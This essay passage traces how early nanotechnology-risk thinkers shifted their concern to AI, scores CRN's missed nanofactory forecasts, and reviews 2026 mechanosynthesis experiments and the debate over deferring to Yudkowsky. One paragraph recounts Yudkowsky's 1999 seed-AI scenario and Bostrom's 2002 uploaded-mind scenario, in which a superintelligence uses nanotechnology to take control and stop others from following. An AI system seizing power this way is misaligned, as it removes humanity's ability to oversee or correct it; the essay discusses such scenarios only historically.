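Drexler had joined FHI in 2011. He kept writing about molecular manufacturing, but he also developed his own account of advanced AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) criticized imagining a superintelligence as a single mind pursuing its goals. At a workshop that January, he presented his alternative in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler 2019). In this framework, AI systems perform tasks, including those that make up research and development. If they automate enough of those tasks, they can improve AI technology and produce new services as people need them, without any one system resembling an independent agent. Drexler's thinking about nanotechnology had shifted in a similar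 way, from free-moving assemblers to factories. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he wrote that the general model fitted reality quite well, although he had not anticipated anything like large language models.

The change at Foresight is more striking because nanotechnology was its original purpose. Foresight Institute's *AI for Safety and Science Nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area* marked the institute's 40th anniversary by announcing two centres that offer money, offices and computing power for AI projects. An earlier Foresight page on the nodes described the concentration of computing power and decision-making as the main risk. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, the call for proposals that closed on 31 October 2026, adds "civilization-destroying capabilities" to the risks. Grants typically range from $30,000 to $100,000, and reviewers consider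 how much a project would reduce existential risk from AI.

Foresight Institute still supports nanotechnology, but as one of the sciences that AI might accelerate. The call lists "automated nanotechnology" among the work that a good transition to advanced AI would make possible. Bostrom had recommended this order, AI before nanotechnology, in 2002.

### Why the concern moved

The simplest explanation is that nanotechnology progressed slowly. Yudkowsky's even-odds date of 2010 passed without a nanofactory, and people lose interest in a danger that keeps failing to arrive. But slow progress doesn't explain why so many of the people who had worried about nanotechnology turned to AI rather than engineered pandemics, which the Oxford respondents thought more likely than AI to kill a million people.

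The ordering argument explains the choice better, at least for SIAI. It gave people a reason to work on AI even while they considered nanotechnology the greater threat. It also implied that everything else depended on whether AI was safe. When nanotechnology failed to arrive, people had less reason to rush AI development but still had reason to worry about its safety.

Progress in machine learning came too late to explain why concern began to shift to AI. SIAI began in 2000, and Sandberg recalls that in FHI's early days most mainstream thinkers did not see AI as advancing very fast. The advances of the 2010s, which surprised even people in the field, probably did more to spread the concern beyond this circle. They are also a more plausible reason for Foresight's recent programmes. In its call for these programmes, Foresight asks for results on "short AGI timelines", meaning that human-level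 AI may be only a few years away.

FHI's funding rose substantially only after the success of *Superintelligence*. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, whereas private individuals had given about £760,000 in total before 2016. These grants therefore can't have started FHI's turn to AI, but they helped the institute grow to about 40 staff and made it far easier to build a career in AI.

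Nanotechnology also remained part of the concern as a tool an AI might use. In *Re: Singularity?* (August 1999), Yudkowsky imagined a seed AI finding a Zyvex laboratory that someone had left connected to the internet with poor security. The whole transition would be over "before anyone has time to panic", which he meant as good news. In 2002, Bostrom described a darker scenario in which an uploaded human mind makes itself superintelligent, perfects designs for nanotechnology, and uses its power to stop anyone else from following.

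## What do the missed nanotechnology forecasts teach about forecasting?

CRN predicted when molecular manufacturing would arrive, and all of its dates have passed without a nanofactory. In early 2003 it said the technology might arrive by 2010, likely would by 2015, and almost certainly would by 2020. By February 2008, when Treder reviewed CRN's first five years, it had postponed those dates by up to five years.

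| | Forecast in 2003 | Forecast by early 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Might arrive | by 2010 | 2010 to 2015 |
| Likely ("more plausibly" in 2008) | by 2015 | 2015 to 2020 |
| Almost certain | by 2020 | 2020 to 2025 |

In 2003, the "likely" date for nanofactories was 12 years away. Five years later it was 7 to 12 years away, so at the far end of the range nanofactories were no closer. One revision doesn't discredit the forecast, since anyone who learns that a project is running late should move the date. But Treder took comfort from the revision. He wrote that mainstream scientists had gone from "never" to "perhaps around 2030 or so", and that the two sides were converging. He did not say which scientists had made these estimates.

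Treder had defended the original dates in November 2006, writing in *Predicting the Future* that CRN had "solid grounds" for them and that it "doesn't claim to predict the future" (Treder, 2006). He meant that nanofactories might look and work quite differently from what people expected. That is a reasonable caveat about the details, but it doesn't weaken the forecast of "almost certainly by 2020".

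Phoenix gave a looser forecast in an August 2003 article that The Kurzweil Library summarizes. He saw "very little doubt" that the technology would arrive within three decades, and thought it might take only ten years. That claim runs to 2033, so it hasn't failed yet. But in the same year, an organization of two people was nearly certain the technology would arrive by 2020 in one place and by 2033 in another, so the dates look more like impressions than the result of a calculation.

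CRN also had a reason to prefer early dates. Treder admitted in 2008 that unless CRN could show the matter was urgent, people might consider its other positions "only of academic interest". The founders may have been sincere, but a group should be especially suspicious of a short timeline if it needs one to get people to listen.

### The scenario in which nobody builds it

In 2007 CRN brought together more than 50 people from six continents to write eight stories about how molecular manufacturing might develop over the next 15 years. In the press release, ScienceBlog's *Scenario Series Depicts Nanotech Revolution*, Treder called that time frame "arguably optimistic" but "by no means outrageous". The four recent events CRN cited in support were all plans or offers of money, not devices that did something new: a US National Research Council study that called for experiments, a request for proposals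 from the US military's research agency DARPA, some British research grants, and a technology roadmap.

One of the eight stories, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *A Goal Postponed*, describes how the effort to build machines that build machines could stall. Laboratories learn to build precise structures on silicon and out of DNA, which prove useful for sensors and electronics. Each success draws interest away from the original goal, and officials start using the term "molecular manufacturing" for the new techniques. A small group, the Nanofactory Collaboration, keeps working on diamond, but delays discourage funders and the lack of funds causes more delays. When the group announces a complete blueprint in 2022, most people reply that they have heard it all before.

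CRN stressed that the scenarios were not predictions. Still, its collaborators imagined in some detail a world with no nanofactory in 2022, which is hard to reconcile with near-certainty about 2020. Even this story was too optimistic about the technology, since it describes a company building precise silicon structures 100 microns across by 2017.

### Why sceptics doubted the dates

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, works with scanning probe microscopes, which can image and move single atoms. He debated Phoenix at length in the mid-2000s. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014), he thought molecular manufacturing was probably possible in principle for a fairly narrow set of materials. His objections concerned the engineering. Until then, researchers had mostly slid atoms across a surface, and nobody had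 built a three-dimensional object one atom at a time while controlling each atom's path. To do that, they would have to know and control the chemistry at the end of the microscope's tip. They would also have to see what they were building, correct errors, and find a way to make large objects quickly.

Self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves, is faster because many assemblies can form at once. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) describes DNA origami, in which a strand of DNA folds into a planned structure, as a significant application. But Moriarty pointed to a conflict between the need for parts to bind weakly at first, so that they can slide into place, and strongly later, so that the product holds together. He also thought researchers had little idea how to get from 20-nanometre structures to millimetre-sized ones.

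Moriarty's optimistic guess was that microscopes might build small three-dimensional particles in about 30 years, around 2044. He considered anything more advanced extremely unlikely before then.

Drexler mostly replied that critics had attacked things he never proposed. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), he says that the chemist Richard Smalley and others criticized a "universal assembler" able to make anything, whereas his 1986 book said that assemblers could not build everything. He proposed starting with a device made of biological molecules that works in liquid. Rather than picking up molecules and putting them down, it would expose chosen sites on a surface, where building blocks drifting in the liquid would attach themselves. Each generation of devices would help build a stiffer and more capable one, until the work could move out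 of liquid.

Drexler also addressed speed. If parts one nanometre apart move at 10 centimetres a second, a single device performs 100 million reactions a second. Drexler cut this to one million to be safe, and calculated that a factory about a metre across could still make the parts for another in roughly 1,000 seconds.

This calculation is about a finished factory, so it doesn't really answer Moriarty's objection that nobody knew how to build one. Like Moriarty, Drexler did not expect nanofactories within ten years.

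### Where the technology stands in 2026

The most advanced published work on placing atoms mechanically comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. Its co-authors include Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, who wrote one of the CRN Task Force's essays. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a microscope in which many tall molecules stand on a surface and a flat silicon chip moves above them. The usual design has one sharp tip that scans a surface. Each molecule is both a probe for imaging the chip and a tool that carries two carbon atoms.

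A transfer goes like this:

1. The researchers use a voltage to knock two hydrogen atoms off the chip, which leaves two reactive silicon atoms.
2. They remove the iodine atom that caps the tool, so that its carbon pair becomes reactive too.
3. They line up the tool with the site, turn off the voltage, and bring the two together in steps of 50 picometres, less than half the length of the carbon pair.
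4. A bond forms between carbon and silicon. When they pull the chip away, the carbon pair breaks off the tool and settles across the two silicon atoms.

The largest pattern was an X made of 18 carbon atoms. The team also added carbon pairs to ones already in place, making four-atom chains. Building two of these chains side by side took four transfers, which succeeded 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time. The team did all of this in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, or about −269°C.

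In the companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) also removed atoms. Their original tool left its carbon behind on bare silicon in only about 54% of attempts. They then made a tool with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of a germanium one. It pulled out a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at the milder temperature of 77 kelvin. They could also remove a stray atom after a mistake, which they call a preliminary form of error correction. The company wants to sell the technology and treats its underlying data as intellectual property, so outsiders can't easily examine the data.

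These experiments answer some of Moriarty's objections. The tools are molecules of known structure, so the researchers know what is on the "tip", and a fresh molecule can image the result. The work also uses silicon, which he considered more promising than diamond. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article from a cryonics organization that hopes to use the technology, points out that Drexler never denied the need for error correction and automation. Both are still needed. If the four transfers are independent, the whole sequence works about 70% of the time. If each step succeeded 97% of the time, a run of 100 steps would succeed about 5% of the time unless someone fixed the errors along the way, and a cubic micron of diamond contains about 176 billion atoms.

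Nobody has used these methods to build a moving part, let alone a machine that makes other machines. Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) describes Drexler's vision as still "far from reality". The Nanofactory Collaboration, a real group that also appears in CRN's scenario, calls the nanofactory "proposed" on its website.

### How much should a missed date count?

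Suppose CRN's "almost certainly by 2020" meant a 95% chance of a nanofactory by then, while a sceptic put the chance at 10%. CRN then gave a 5% chance of no nanofactory, and the sceptic gave 90%. When 2020 ends without one, the evidence favours the sceptic by 0.90 / 0.05, or 18 to 1. Someone who had trusted CRN nine times as much as the sceptic should now trust the sceptic twice as much as CRN.

The result depends heavily on what probability "almost certainly" meant. If it meant 90%, the ratio is 9 to 1, and if it meant 99%, the ratio is 90 to 1. CRN never gave numbers, so it is hard to say exactly how wrong it was. "Might become a reality by 2010" is even harder to score, because almost nothing that happened could have contradicted it.

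CRN's miss is strong evidence against its sense of timing, but hardly any evidence that nanofactories are impossible. Someone who thought they were physically impossible would have given their arrival a 0% chance, while the sceptic gave it 10%. Their non-arrival favours the first view over the sceptic's by only 1.00 / 0.90, or about 1.1 to 1.

### Did the advocates slow the field down?

CRN's dates seem to have assumed that someone would make a serious effort, and nobody did. In 2014 Phoenix told GiveWell that the world was spending roughly $1 million a year on molecular manufacturing, excluding any secret projects. An estimate such as "ten years with proper funding" can't be proved wrong if the funding never arrives. CRN's published dates had no such condition, so they were also predictions about what funders and scientists would do.

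Phoenix said scientists in the field began to face career limits in the mid-1990s. Some colleagues doubted the technology was possible. Leaders of the wider nanotechnology industry also opposed it because they worried that talk of its dangers would lead politicians to cut the industry's funding. Adam Marblestone of MIT, who stressed that he was no expert on the history, gave a similar account in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Adam Marblestone on August 27, 2014* (2014). He said futurist rhetoric made catastrophic risks seem closer than they were. The vision lost credibility, and many scientists stayed away from a field they associated with speculation and alarm.

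Luke Muehlhauser, who had led SIAI after Vassar, put more of the blame on the advocates. His *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), a study of how young fields grow written partly with AI safety in mind, compared molecular nanotechnology with cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope of later revival. Advocates of both sought public attention before they had done much technical work, and were dismissive of scientists in neighboring fields, chemists for nanotechnology and cryobiologists for cryonics. Those scientists resented the attention and shut the newcomers out, so the new fields lost the people and money they most needed.

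If this is right, warning that a technology is imminent can help to delay it. But Muehlhauser was very unsure that these mistakes mattered much, and acknowledged that doubts about whether the ideas would work might entirely explain the slow growth. His detailed examples of exclusion, such as scientists blocking people from joining professional societies, are also all about cryonics. The harm to careers that Phoenix and Marblestone describe fits his account, but it also fits the simpler explanation, since scientists avoid ideas they think won't work.

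### Yudkowsky's date and the argument over deference

CRN's forecasts mattered less to later debates than one by Yudkowsky, who in 1999 expected nanotechnology "no later than 2010" and feared that it would wipe out humanity. In 2022 Yudkowsky was saying that AI was almost certain to do so. Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people should give this estimate no more weight than that of any other thoughtful person who had spent a long time on the subject. He thought the 1999 forecast was one of several that showed a habit of dramatic overconfidence. He called his examples "cherry-picked" and acknowledged that Yudkowsky had been about 20 at the time and had since disavowed his early work.

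One objection was that this was like digging up someone's bad school essay. A more interesting one, from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, was that people who break new ground will get some things badly wrong, and those with clean records have mostly avoided big claims. In Ngo's view, Yudkowsky is worth listening to because he notices which ideas matter, and readers can correct for his overconfidence. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research and everyone else gives them 10%. If readers halve his figure to 45% and give it 30% of the weight, the combined estimate is 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10, or about 20%. That doubles the value of funding him compared with ignoring his view, a difference Ngo thought was small next to the other uncertainties in such decisions.

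Another commenter replied that the exact probability can matter a lot. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic helps in only one future out of 10,000. If the figure is 50%, prevention helps in half of them, which makes the same work 5,000 times as valuable. Ngo answered that one can't use a single number from Yudkowsky without the rest of his outlook, including his pessimism about how much money can do for AI safety.

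Garfinkel later conceded that it was fair to call his main claim "importantly under-supported", because he had never properly weighed Yudkowsky's errors against his originality and long study of the subject. He also wished he had explained that he chose the first examples that came to mind. But he rejected the comparison with a school essay, because few young people decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organization to deal with it. He still believed that having an idea first doesn't make someone a reliable judge of how likely it is.

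The missed date is a fair reason not to adopt Yudkowsky's probabilities wholesale, but his arguments about AI still have to be judged on their merits.

### Does the analogy with AI hold?

SIAI also missed a date for AI. In 2001 it guessed that its own system would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In 2010 this forecast would have looked much like the nanotechnology ones, since in each case a small group of enthusiasts had named a year that passed without the technology they predicted.

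AI then advanced rapidly, and by late 2026 AI systems could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Someone who had concluded from SIAI's failure that powerful AI was a fantasy would have been badly wrong.

Although the technology came, SIAI was wrong about the date and the route. Its plan relied on a few brilliant programmers with a deep theory, whereas Garfinkel notes that progress has come largely from huge amounts of data and computing power.

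Three signs would have helped an observer tell the cases of AI and nanotechnology apart, at least from the mid-2010s. AI had working prototypes that people could use. Programs that recognized images or translated text were crude versions of something more general. Nanotechnology had useful products too, such as better sunscreen, but these were not early versions of a nanofactory. AI researchers also had shared tests on which scores rose year after year, while CRN had been pointing to studies and roadmaps. And AI attracted billions of dollars, compared with Phoenix's $1 million a year.

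The signs reinforce one another. A better AI model earns money, which pays for a larger and more general one. In CRN's story about the postponed goal, each partial success instead led people away from the general machine. It therefore matters whether a technology's early versions pay for later ones, and a forecaster can investigate this before there is much of a trend to measure.

But these signs appear late. An observer relying on them in 2003 would have ignored AI along with nanotechnology, and anyone who waits for them has less time to prepare. They are better for deciding when to revise a forecast than for predicting the year a technology will arrive.

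Marblestone suggested something similar for molecular manufacturing in 2014. He proposed watching whether researchers could build in three dimensions, use more kinds of raw material, make larger objects and sell products. As of 2026, CBN has made a small start on building in three dimensions with its four-atom chains, and has backing from the Canadian government and a banknote company. Its largest carbon pattern is still 18 atoms, and it has not yet turned the method into a product.
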